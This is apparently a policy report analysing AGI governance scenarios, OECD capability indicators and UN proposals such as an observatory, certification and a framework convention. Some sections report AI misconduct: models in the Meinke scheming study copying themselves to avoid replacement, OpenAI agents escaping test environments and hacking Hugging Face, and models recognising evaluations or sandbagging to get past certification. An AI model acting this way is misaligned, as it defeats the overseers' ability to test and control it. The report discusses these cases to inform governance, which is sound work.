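Cordeiro is much more hopeful. At a conference in Istanbul in October 2025, he presented a scenario in which a nuclear war between the two Koreas is averted in 2032 and a robot becomes prime minister of Japan in 2035. Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) credits the prime minister with preventing the war, although that was three years before the robot took office. The scenario depends on AGI having better judgment than human leaders, and Cordeiro told the audience that human stupidity worried him more than AI. The turning point is the Korean crisis, and the institution that succeeds is a national government led by a machine.

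In both stories an AI prevents a nuclear war. Governments learn nothing from this in Wood's story, while in Cordeiro's the Japanese make a machine their prime minister. The rule that the Delphi participants liked best, an off switch that an AGI cannot disable, would cause a problem in Cordeiro's ending, because whoever held the switch could remove the head of Japan's government.

Both stories closely reflect their authors' opinions. Wood and Cordeiro co-wrote a book about curing ageing, but they disagree about how much caution AI requires. On a panel at the same conference, Wood argued for a precautionary approach to AGI, while Goertzel argued for a "proactionary" one, which gives more weight to what is lost by holding technology back. Goertzel also thought that open, decentralised development could reduce international tension. Glenn's hopes are mainly social. In a contribution to the Imagining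 the Digital Future Center's *AI's impact by 2040, theme 5*, he described an ideal 2040 in which a "self-actualization economy" has begun.

### Scenarios from governments and think tanks

Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 in October 2023, shortly before the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In one, a large laboratory launches a service that it calls AGI. The evidence seems to support the name, but nobody can test such a general system in all its uses. In another, AI disappoints its investors and is only a little better than the tools of 2023. Actual progress has already gone further than that. The office did not propose an institution to bring about international cooperation.

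*Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (2024) comes from the expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It selects ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The priorities include "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI and international cooperation to restrain competitive races. The experts disagreed about AGI, but their priorities did not depend on its arrival. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios for the technology itself, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It contains no design for a global institution.

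Think tanks have used the term AGI more freely. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report by Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, urged governments to prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The World Economic Forum has a council on AGI, and the Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* lists two papers from April 2026 on international collaboration, one of which outlines a framework for global governance and risk management.

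*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. It arranges them roughly by the speed of AI progress and the degree to which a few developers control the most advanced systems. The number of developers matters a lot for governance. Governments could negotiate with three companies able to build AGI, but with three hundred they would probably have to control something that all the companies needed, such as chips.

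In the centre's slowest scenario, a shortage of training data limits progress and models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026. This scenario has not happened. A set of scenarios is not a prediction, but events can still rule out individual scenarios, and planners should then give those less attention.

### The OECD AI Capability Indicators

A scenario is more useful if governments can tell which one they are in. Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, a set of slides, mentions an OECD announcement on 3 June 2025 that it would create indicators of progress towards AGI. The OECD in fact published a first version that day. Its AI Capability Indicators compare AI with human abilities on nine scales:

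- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists solved long ago, and level 5 matches full human ability. Experts place AI on a scale by comparing what it can reliably do with a description of each level. In the first version, which covered systems up to late 2024, AI was at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

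Governments could use the scales as an early warning by agreeing in advance how to respond to each rise in level. For instance, an AI reaching level 4 in problem solving might oblige them to introduce licensing laws, and one reaching level 4 in both problem solving and learning and memory might also bring unannounced inspections. They would have to choose scales that suited their definition of AGI. An AI that could do any office job but could not pick up a cup would score badly on manipulation, but would still count as AGI under most definitions because they concern cognitive tasks. Averaging the nine scores would hide which abilities it lacked. It would also wrongly treat the steps between levels as equal, when the levels only show order and moving from 2 to 3 may be much easier than moving from 4 to 5.

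Delay is a bigger problem. The first version came out about six months after the systems it covered. At the pace METR now reports, the length of task AI can complete would roughly triple in that time. The scales also do not directly measure whether a system can improve itself, which is central to the Millennium Project's definition of AGI. An early-warning office would therefore need a faster measure too, perhaps METR's time horizons, and could use the OECD scales to check whether progress in software had spread to other abilities.

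### Testing the licensing plan against Wood's scenario

The Millennium Project wrote its scenarios first in an earlier study on work and technology to 2050. According to the project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*, 29 national workshops then used them to identify actions, which the project condensed to 90 for a global panel to assess. In the AGI study, participants rated the rules before the scenarios were written. The rules can still be tested against a scenario, and Wood's is detailed enough for this.

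If governments adopt the project's licensing plan on Glenn's timetable, national licensing systems would be in place by about late 2028. In the slides, which date from about autumn 2025, Glenn wants these systems within three years, along with a General Assembly session on AGI that leads to an international agency.

| Date in the scenario | Event | What the plan needs by then | Where it could break |
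|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | A UN assembly avoids the subject of advanced AI | An agenda limited to AGI | Delegates have more urgent concerns |
| 2028 | Terrorists use a commercial AI to design a virus | A licence for that AI, with tests for biological misuse | The AI may not count as AGI |
| July 2029 | A sect's AI nearly starts a nuclear war | A way to find unlicensed systems | Rival states distrust each other's evidence |
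| Early 2030s | Secret developers race to superintelligence | Inspection of data centres outside the scheme | Nobody knows where to look, or owners refuse |
| By the end of 2035 | Malware sets off nuclear weapons | Rules for military AI | The plan covers only nonmilitary AGI |

The scenario's UN assembly never took place, but a real one could easily have the same problem. A special session on AI in general would attract speeches about every use of AI, so it makes sense that Glenn insists on a session specifically about AGI.

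The Millennium Project's definition of AGI would probably be the next thing to fail. The terrorists in 2028 use AI from a known company with a product on sale, the kind of developer that licensing handles best. However, that AI might fall outside the definition and need no licence, even if it could help someone design a pandemic. One way to fix this would be to require a licence for any system that exceeds a threshold in tests of dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Even then, an agency that opened in late 2028 might not have had time to test anything.

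Wood anticipates this weakness. His list of humanity's mistakes includes drawing too sharp a line between narrow and general AI and making different groups responsible for each. The Millennium Project's two-part UN convention would draw a similar line. It could work if someone were responsible for systems near the boundary.

The plan would do better in 2029. After the near-war, the sect restarts its AI in a new server farm, although its plot has already become public. The plan's power to cut off repeat offenders' chips and electricity would help, since a server farm needs large amounts of both. But the plan would still lack evidence that rival governments would believe. An international observatory, another of Glenn's proposals, could provide it if its own staff examined the system and reported to everyone at once. The observatory would have to be working before July 2029, because the sect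 later obtains a leaked copy of an unfinished superintelligence.

That leak comes from an unstable insider at the company building it. Licensing rules on security and staff vetting might have prevented the leak, but only if the company had applied for a licence. A secret developer would not apply, so inspectors would first have to find its data centre.

A plan that stopped the pandemic or the leak might also have prevented the nuclear launch at the end of the scenario. But if events did reach that stage, licensing every civilian company would not stop the launch. A government using this test would want a separate agreement on AI in nuclear command, which could start before anyone had agreed on a definition of AGI.

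### What scenarios leave out

This test found two real weaknesses in the plan, the definition of AGI and the military gap. Planners can accept that these weaknesses exist even if they find the story of a sect trying to start a nuclear war in July 2029 absurd. They should be more careful with the story's explanations. Wood blames the failed assembly partly on accelerationists who manipulate campaigners for ethical AI. A campaigner might answer that discrimination and job losses deserve a UN assembly in their own right, and could write an equally coherent story in which fear of superintelligence distracts governments from both.

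Later events also can't easily prove a warning wrong. Wood calls his story "self-unfulfilling", meaning that he hopes readers will prevent it, and he introduced all but one of the stories in his *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (2024) as "self-blocking prophecies". If the catastrophe never happens, the warning may have helped prevent it or may have been mistaken. Scenarios without probabilities are also of limited use to a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on an AGI agency, because it needs some idea of how likely each future is. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* recommends combining scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, which would help with both problems.

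Quantified projections also have a poor record. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

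Errors in this direction are especially bad for slow plans. Glenn's 2023 estimates, ten years each for governance and AGI, left no margin for AGI to arrive early. Suppose 2033 was a reasonable date for AGI at the old pace of progress. At the end of 2026, seven years of progress at that pace would remain. If AGI requires only that remaining progress, METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed would shorten the wait to about three and a half years, putting AGI in mid-2030. METR's uncertainty range gives dates from early 2029 to the first half of 2032. Governance would still be due in 2033, because better AI does not speed up treaty ratification.

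This is a rough illustration, not a forecast. Revenue and mathematics scores do not measure AGI, and 18 months is a short record. AI researchers have been far too optimistic in the past. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Even so, a ten-year plan now needs a good argument that AGI will be late, and Todd's results make that argument harder to believe.

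Glenn has shortened his own timetable from ten years to three, which leaves very little time to negotiate a treaty and set up an agency. Tying obligations to what AI can do instead of to dates would be more practical. Wood recommends agreeing on "canary signals" in advance, so that governments cannot quietly change the criteria when a warning comes. States could negotiate inspection rules now and have them take effect when AI reaches an agreed level of capability, although they would have to build the inspectorate beforehand. Domestic licensing laws could start sooner, since a country can pass them alone.

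The Millennium Project's next study, on how AGI could affect social cohesion, also uses 2035 as its horizon. The study's Real-Time Delphi was open in October 2026, according to Wood's *AGI and Social Coherence* (2026).

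## The expert panel report to the UN Council of Presidents

Glenn's three-year timetable begins with a General Assembly session on AGI. In an open letter dated 9 September 2024, The Millennium Project had asked Philémon Yang, the Assembly's incoming president, for such a session. According to the *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), its signatories were 230 leaders in politics, business and research. They wanted the session to create a "committee of the willing" to draft the two-part convention the project had proposed that June, and hoped an agency for all forms of AI would follow.

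When the project announced the letter, it said its Delphi survey had found that a stakeholder body working with AI was the most likely to keep AI in line with human rights. The survey's ratings were too close to show this.

### From the open letter to the panel

Yang did not get a special session started, but the Council of Presidents took up the subject within weeks. Until then it had shown only a passing interest in AI. The declaration it adopted in Doha in May 2024 was mostly about wars and the climate, with a clause on the "risks of unchecked evolution of artificial intelligence". Al-Thani (2024) sent the text to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 9 May 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Qatar*. In October, the Council's Seoul Declaration called for a panel of AGI experts. News coverage of the Seoul meeting was still mostly about wars, as in The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses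 concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024).

On dw2, Wood quotes an extract from the "Seoul agreement" with a definition of AGI under which an AGI can edit its own code. This definition may not be the former presidents' own. The extract also appears, almost word for word, in the panel's terms of reference, and it begins by describing the Seoul Declaration, so it is presumably not part of the declaration itself. The definition can be confidently attributed only to whoever drafted the terms of reference.

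Those terms appear in the appendix to The Millennium Project's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie* (2025), the Dutch edition of the panel's report. They called for five to eight experts to meet online from January 2025 and have a first report ready for the Council's spring meeting in Bratislava. The drafters also settled much of what the experts would conclude in advance. The report was to "stress the urgency of addressing AGI issues as soon as possible", and the drafters already thought a special session was probably the fastest and cheapest way to start a worldwide conversation. They also wanted the report to cover action by companies, but all four of the panel's recommendations are for the UN.

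The final panel had nine members, including Glenn, who chaired it. Bengio and Russell were the best-known scientists. Lan Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Joon Ho Kwak advises South Korea's AI safety institute. Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer, works on international AI policy at an American think tank. The others were Todorova; Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and José Jaime Villalobos, a Costa Rican expert in international law who works at the institute. Five of the nine, including Glenn, had already contributed to the Millennium Project's study of AGI.

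Lan Xue's membership is probably the panel's greatest political asset, because very few documents on AGI have the support of both a Chinese government adviser and leading Western computer scientists. The panel was less balanced in other ways. Every member thought AGI might well arrive this decade, so nobody was there to argue for waiting. None came from Africa or worked for a company building AGI.

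Fourteen former presidents, a record number, attended the Bratislava meeting on 8 and 9 April 2025. In the final draft of the *Bratislava Declaration* (Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, 2025), they welcomed the panel's interim report, asked the panel to finish it, and wanted their chairman to send it to the Assembly's president for "consideration and further action". They did not endorse the recommendations or call for a special session on AGI, though they supported one on the UN's 80th anniversary. The panel's final report came out on 28 May.

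### Who issued the warning

According to Joselgina's *Former Prime Minister Han Seung-soo Elected Chair*, the Council resumed meeting in October 2022 and elected Han, a former prime minister of South Korea, as its chair. Han appointed the AGI panel. Wood likens the Council to Britain's House of Lords, but the comparison overstates the Council's power, since the Lords can amend and delay laws.

Governments have disagreed about whether the Council should even have observer status, which lets an organisation follow the Assembly's work without a vote. Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine proposed it in 2009. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* records that some delegations objected that the Council did not qualify because it was not an intergovernmental organisation, and the sponsors withdrew the proposal. In Bratislava, the former presidents still hoped for observer status.

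Nine outside experts wrote the report for retired officials. The General Assembly had not voted on it, and the panel did not speak for the Secretary-General. Some news outlets nonetheless attributed the report to the UN itself. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* said the United Nations had issued a warning. Radiance News' *UN Sounds Alarm as AI Nears Human-Like Intelligence* (2025), which relied on NDTV, went further and credited "the UN's top leadership".

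The headline would have been much more accurate in September 2026. By then, Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### The argument for acting now

The main text of the report is only about seven pages long. Its argument has five steps:

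1. Developers may build AGI before 2030.
2. Some of the harm it does may be irreversible.
3. Competition rewards companies and countries that hurry.
4. National and international institutions take years to build.
5. The General Assembly should therefore start now.

The claim about timing has held up best. The panel based it partly on METR's early measurements of AI time horizons, corporate investment, and the use of AI in AI research. The time horizons, the investment and the use of AI in research have all grown since. The newer difficulty is that AGI may already have arrived, at least under the panel's loose definition. The Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* (March 2026) says that the journal *Nature* had announced early forms of AGI. A plan to prepare for AGI in advance is harder to explain if some of its supporters think AGI is already here.

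The evidence for irreversible harm is weaker. The panel cited *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), in which Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving people would help them reach it. In one test, models learned that their operators were about to replace them, and some tried to copy themselves to another server. These experiments show that a model may resist its operators in a staged setting, but not that it could survive outside that setting or that nobody could switch it off.

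In a real break-in in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident makes the expert panel's concern about control more credible, although a break-in at one company is far from an irreversible loss of control. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the UN's Scientific Panel studied the incident and saw a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

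The panel exaggerated when it wrote that the race forces companies to put all their effort into capabilities instead of safety, since the leading companies employ safety researchers. It is plausible, though, that competition leads companies to put less effort into safety than they otherwise would. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Companies may want common rules because each would fall behind if it slowed down alone, though they may also hope to shape the rules in their favour.

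The weakest step in the panel's argument is the last one, from the need for global action to the General Assembly. In simplified form, a measure is worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe without government action, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of the risk the measure would remove, is greater than the measure's cost. The panel argued that the loss would be enormous and that the chance is high enough to worry about, but it wrote very little about how much of the risk a measure would remove. If the United States and China ignored an Assembly session, the session could remove almost none of it.

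The panel argued that only the UN seems well placed to represent every country and reduce geopolitical divisions. This is a good reason to give all countries a say, since people everywhere would have to live with an AGI built in one or two of them. The argument is weaker as a case for UN control of AGI, because the General Assembly cannot force those countries to comply. A session would take so little effort that even a small chance of changing their behaviour might justify it. A new treaty or agency would take far more, so it needs better evidence that it would work.

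### The six consequences of inaction

The panel listed six outcomes that early action might prevent. The last column of the table shows whether each would require AGI, a question the panel did not discuss.

| Outcome | How it could happen | Would it require AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible consequences | Self-improving AIs become part of infrastructure and escape human oversight | Probably |
| Weapons of mass destruction | AGI helps states or criminals build them, or controls swarms of autonomous weapons | No |
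| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Criminals or terrorists use AGI against power grids, banks or hospitals | No |
| Concentrated power, inequality and instability | A few countries or companies monopolise AGI, and others may fight over it | Partly |
| Existential risks | People misuse AGI, or it seeks power to protect its own goals | Probably |
| Loss of benefits | Poor management costs humanity new cures and an end to poverty | Partly |

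Weapons and cyberattacks are the most immediate dangers, and governments could weaken their response by treating them as AGI problems. The terrorists' virus in Wood's scenario is one example. In a real case, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Governments could treat that intrusion as a problem without first deciding whether the agent was an AGI.

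The sixth outcome is the hardest to defend as an argument for global governance. The panel wrote that guaranteeing AGI's benefits for everyone requires such governance. A catastrophe would destroy those benefits, and without international rules poor countries might get few of them. But one company could develop a new cancer drug without any UN agreement, and a slow licensing system might delay it. The panel needed to compare the benefits that bad AI could destroy with those that governance could delay, but it did not.

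### A Global AGI Observatory

The first recommendation is for an observatory that would track research relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings. The Carnegie Council (2023) had already proposed a Global AI Observatory that would work with governments as the IPCC does, but much faster.

A company might discover in private tests that its newest model can do most of the work of its research staff. The observatory could give a useful warning only if the company told it or its own analysts noticed signs from outside. The analysts would then have to check the evidence and alert governments, ideally before the company used the model to build a stronger one. The observatory would therefore need access to unreleased models, its own technical staff, and an agreed threshold for raising the alarm. The panel suggested that it draw on the Scientific Panel and on UNESCO's Readiness Assessment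 Methodology. The UNESCO tool would help little with this, because it assesses how well countries have prepared for AI rather than how capable the technology is.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle. The companies and governments nearest to AGI have strong reasons to hide how near they are, and an observatory set up by an Assembly resolution could not compel them to disclose anything. A warning to all 193 members would also reveal to a developer's rivals that they were behind, which might speed up the race. However, national laws could require disclosure to the observatory, and its staff could describe a danger without revealing how to reproduce it. Outsiders can also see some evidence of progress. A July 2026 briefing paper from the World Economic Forum's council on AGI, which Bengio co-chairs, suggests that advances in AI may show up first in cybersecurity.

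An early-warning service would also need to be fast. The Scientific Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September 2026, about two months after the event, which is quick for a UN body but much too slow for early warning.

### Certification, and models that recognise tests

The report seems to have first appeared without the text of its recommendation on certification. Both the Dutch edition and the English text that Wood quotes repeat an earlier paragraph about preparing for AGI in its place, presumably because of an editing mistake. The intended text appears in slides by Glenn and in The Millennium Project's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025), the Portuguese edition. It proposes an international system to identify best practices and certify the security, development and use of AGI. Assessors would verify that developers had built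 an AGI securely, that it was under control and did not deceive people, and that it was aligned with human values.

Secure development is the easiest of these to certify. An inspector can check who has access to a model, how the company vets its staff, and whether it records every change. Alignment is much harder to certify, because governments disagree about human values and because a dangerous model might behave well only during tests.

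The panel knew about the second problem. One of its footnotes cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, that Claude 3.7 often recognized when it was in an alignment evaluation. The panel cited it to support a point about AGI outpacing human understanding and did not connect it with certification. Newer models seem much more likely to suspect that they are being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

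If a model passes all *n* independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 0.1%. A model doing a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 of them, but a government might accept that if the failures were minor.

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it instead behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, which happens 96% of the time, only the other 120 tests are informative, and the limit rises to 2.5%, or 25,000 failures a day. The limit may be higher still, since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in the reasoning that testers can read. This does not mean that Mythos 5.2 is hiding bad behaviour, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it normally would.

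Testers can respond by using recordings of real work, so that tests look like ordinary tasks. They can also study the network's internal activity for signs that the model has noticed a test, and see whether it behaves differently when they suppress those signs. They can keep monitoring the model after its release. Each of these helps, but realistic tests of dangerous behaviour are hard to write, methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are still imperfect, and monitoring may detect a catastrophe only after it has started. Testers also have to keep their methods secret from the models. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored them.

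Nobody can yet certify that a highly capable model is aligned. The best defence of the panel's proposal is that a certificate could make a narrower claim that a particular version stayed within agreed limits in specified tests, and that the controls around it held even when testers assumed the model was trying to get past them. Buyers and governments could use such a certificate, provided it expired whenever the developer changed the model, but politicians and customers might read it as a guarantee of safety.

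### A framework convention with risk tiers and red lines

The proposed UN Framework Convention on AGI would aim to manage AGI's risks and distribute its benefits fairly. Its most distinctive feature is a set of risk tiers, with more dangerous systems requiring stronger international action, from technical standards and licensing up to joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI. The convention would also contain "red lines or tripwires". A tripwire is a measured ability that triggers an agreed response.

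The panel did not define the tiers, but they might work as follows. A model that writes ordinary software might only have to meet a technical standard. If tests showed that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, it would hit a tripwire, and its developer would need a licence and much stronger security. A model able to do AI research without people might be legal only in a laboratory run jointly by several countries. Like other thresholds based on ability, these tiers would largely avoid the dispute over what counts as AGI. However, they would depend heavily on the tests, and a model that could recognise a test might deliberately do badly to stay in a lower tier.

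American opposition is the main obstacle. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Borenstein reported. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue on AI drift towards global governance. A convention without the United States would not bind the country where several leading companies are based.

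Supporters can reply that other countries still control their own markets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. If enough large economies did this under a common convention, American companies might follow its rules to keep their customers there, whatever their own government thought. That could work for products sold abroad, but not for a model that a company used only in its own research or an army kept secret.

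Red lines have attracted wider support than the convention. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at leading AI companies, asked governments to put red lines in place by the end of 2026. During the Assembly's opening week in September 2026, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, which was the closest governments came to red lines that week. The declaration is not a treaty, and the countries that joined it are a small minority of UN members.

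### A feasibility study for an agency

The panel was most cautious about creating an agency. The signatories of the 2024 letter had hoped for a convention that would lead to one, but the panel asked only for an accelerated feasibility study. It noted that people had suggested an agency like the IAEA, and added that AGI is much more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

This is the easiest recommendation to carry out. The Assembly often asks the Secretary-General for reports, no permanent member can veto such a request, and a study would need only a modest budget and a few good lawyers and engineers. To be useful, the study would have to answer specific questions, such as which powers the agency would need, which of those would require a treaty, and what the agency could do if the largest developers stayed out.

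Critics could object that governments commission studies to avoid decisions, and that a two-year study followed by years of negotiation would come too late if AGI could arrive before 2030. Supporters could answer that governments are unlikely to negotiate over an agency that nobody has costed or designed, and that national licensing could go ahead in the meantime. The study would waste time only if governments delayed other measures until it was finished.

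Glenn has since described the recommendations more forcefully than the panel did. The report proposed that the Assembly consider all four at its session, but in slides from autumn 2025, Glenn wanted it to "discuss and agree to" them.

### The fate of the special session

When the panel published its report, Di Berardo wrote that the Assembly's president had formally received it, that discussions about implementing it were under way, and that official UN briefings should follow within months. In September 2025 Glenn addressed the Council in New York and joined a dinner with the new Assembly president, Annalena Baerbock, according to The Millennium Project (2025). The guests discussed AGI, UN reform, and the choice of the next Secretary-General. Glenn briefed the Council again in May 2026.

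These events did not produce a special session, and on 16 March 2026, ten months after the report came out, the Club of Rome was still asking for one. Its press release, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), called the session an "emergency" one, although an emergency special session is a separate UN procedure for threats to peace. In the Club of Rome letter, Glenn and the other signatories also asked for the report's "immediate distribution to UN Member States" and a briefing on it, which suggests that neither had happened in the way they wanted.

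Both letters were addressed to people who could help but could not grant what the letters asked for. That requires a request from the Security Council or from a majority of member states, now 97 governments. It is unclear whether any government has made one. Neither the panel's press release nor the Club of Rome's letter names a government in favour, and Glenn used his slides to encourage readers to write to their president or foreign minister. Wood had recommended much the same in May 2025, but was pessimistic about whether the Assembly would ever give AGI enough attention.

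Distributing the report would be much easier, because a single ambassador can ask the Secretary-General to circulate a text as an official Assembly document. Qatar's ambassador did this with the Council's Doha Declaration. The report would then reach all governments, though this would not mean that they agreed with it.

Governments have meanwhile found other places to discuss AI. In August 2025 the Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes. At the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The expert panel had argued that a session on AGI would fulfil a promise in the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future to hold a global dialogue on AI governance. Governments that do not want an AGI session can now reply that the UN has already kept this promise by setting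 up the Global Dialogue.

Other initiatives cover parts of two of the report's recommendations. The Scientific Panel does some of what the observatory would do, and Bengio now co-chairs it, according to a United Nations transcript. But governments agreed to create it in September 2024, before the AGI panel existed, and the AGI panel's report treats it as a separate body that the observatory would support. The 22-country declaration overlaps with the convention's red lines, although there is no evidence that the report inspired it. Company leaders at the Security Council requested common standards for testing models, which would be a first step towards certification.

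The Future of Life Institute, which has ties to two of the nine panel members, now directs its most urgent demands at national governments. In response to the September meetings, Aguirre called on every country to require licences before companies develop or release AI systems, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself.

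## The UN advisory body, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's AI bodies came out of a separate process, which Secretary-General António Guterres started a year before the Council of Presidents took up AGI. In October 2023 he formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominees. The body held 18 specialist discussions, reviewed more than 250 written submissions and released its final report on 19 September 2024, according to its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). It recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, both of which now exist, but did not recommend an international AI agency.

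### Why the Advisory Body did not ask for an agency

The best-known finding of *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives. These were agreements and declarations from outside the UN, such as the OECD's 2019 AI principles and the Bletchley Park summit declaration. Of the 118 countries, 48 were in the UN's African group, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. Only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives.

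The choice of initiatives partly explains these numbers. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, open only to G7 members, so no more than seven countries could have had a full score. The count also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, all of which had nearly universal support. Even so, most African governments had played no part in writing rules that could affect the AI their citizens use.

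The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of technical standards and definitions, since standards bodies do not agree on what words like "fairness" and "safety" mean.
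4. A network of training centres would help officials, researchers and entrepreneurs in countries with little AI expertise.
5. A global fund would pay for computing, data and testing tools in those countries.
6. A data framework would set common principles for the material that developers use to train AI.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the rest.

None of these could stop a company from training a model. During their consultations, the advisory body's members had met people who expected boundless wealth from AI and others who feared extinction. They did not know which future was more likely, so they concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks. They also cited the difficulty of building large international institutions and preferred a network with a small staff.

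The Advisory Body said the world might need an institution with more money and authority if the risks became "more acute" and the stakes for AI's opportunities rose. Its work could include monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency responses. The Advisory Body compared this with how the development of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had led to regimes that limit their spread.

### Whether those conditions now hold

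If read literally, both conditions have been met. The risks are more acute than in September 2024 because public AI models can complete much longer tasks on their own, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. The opportunities have also grown, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

However, the Advisory Body set no threshold and named nobody to decide when AI had crossed one. Its historical examples, which include two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons, suggest a high threshold. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and a government that opposes an agency can reasonably point this out. A supporter can answer that it is unwise to wait for a disaster that might be irreversible.

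The other half of the Advisory Body's reasoning was about what governments would accept, and their agreement has become harder to get. The United States now openly opposes global control of AI. The conditions for reconsidering an agency have arguably been met, but creating one would probably be more difficult now than in 2024.

### What the General Assembly agreed to

Three days after the Advisory Body's report came out, governments decided to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. They settled the details eleven months later in resolution A/RES/79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* praises this as a rare consensus at a difficult time for international cooperation. Consensus here means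 only that no government insisted on a vote, and a government can let a resolution pass without strongly supporting it.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications and recommends 40 people for the Panel, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members must be experts in AI or a related field, and the group must be balanced by region and gender. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

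The present members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, so China and the United States, which develop nearly all the leading models, together supply a tenth of the Panel. Choosing members purely for their knowledge of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, would produce a very different group, with a much weaker claim to speak to every government.

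The Assembly agreed to less than the Advisory Body had proposed.

| | Advisory Body, 2024 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's publications | An annual report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports on new risks | An annual report, with thematic briefs when the Panel considers them necessary |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | Participants share them voluntarily at the Dialogue | Not among the topics listed |
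| Staff | A new AI office | Existing UN staff and budgets, with voluntary donations |

The third row has turned out to matter most, because the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face less than a year after governments left incidents off the list.

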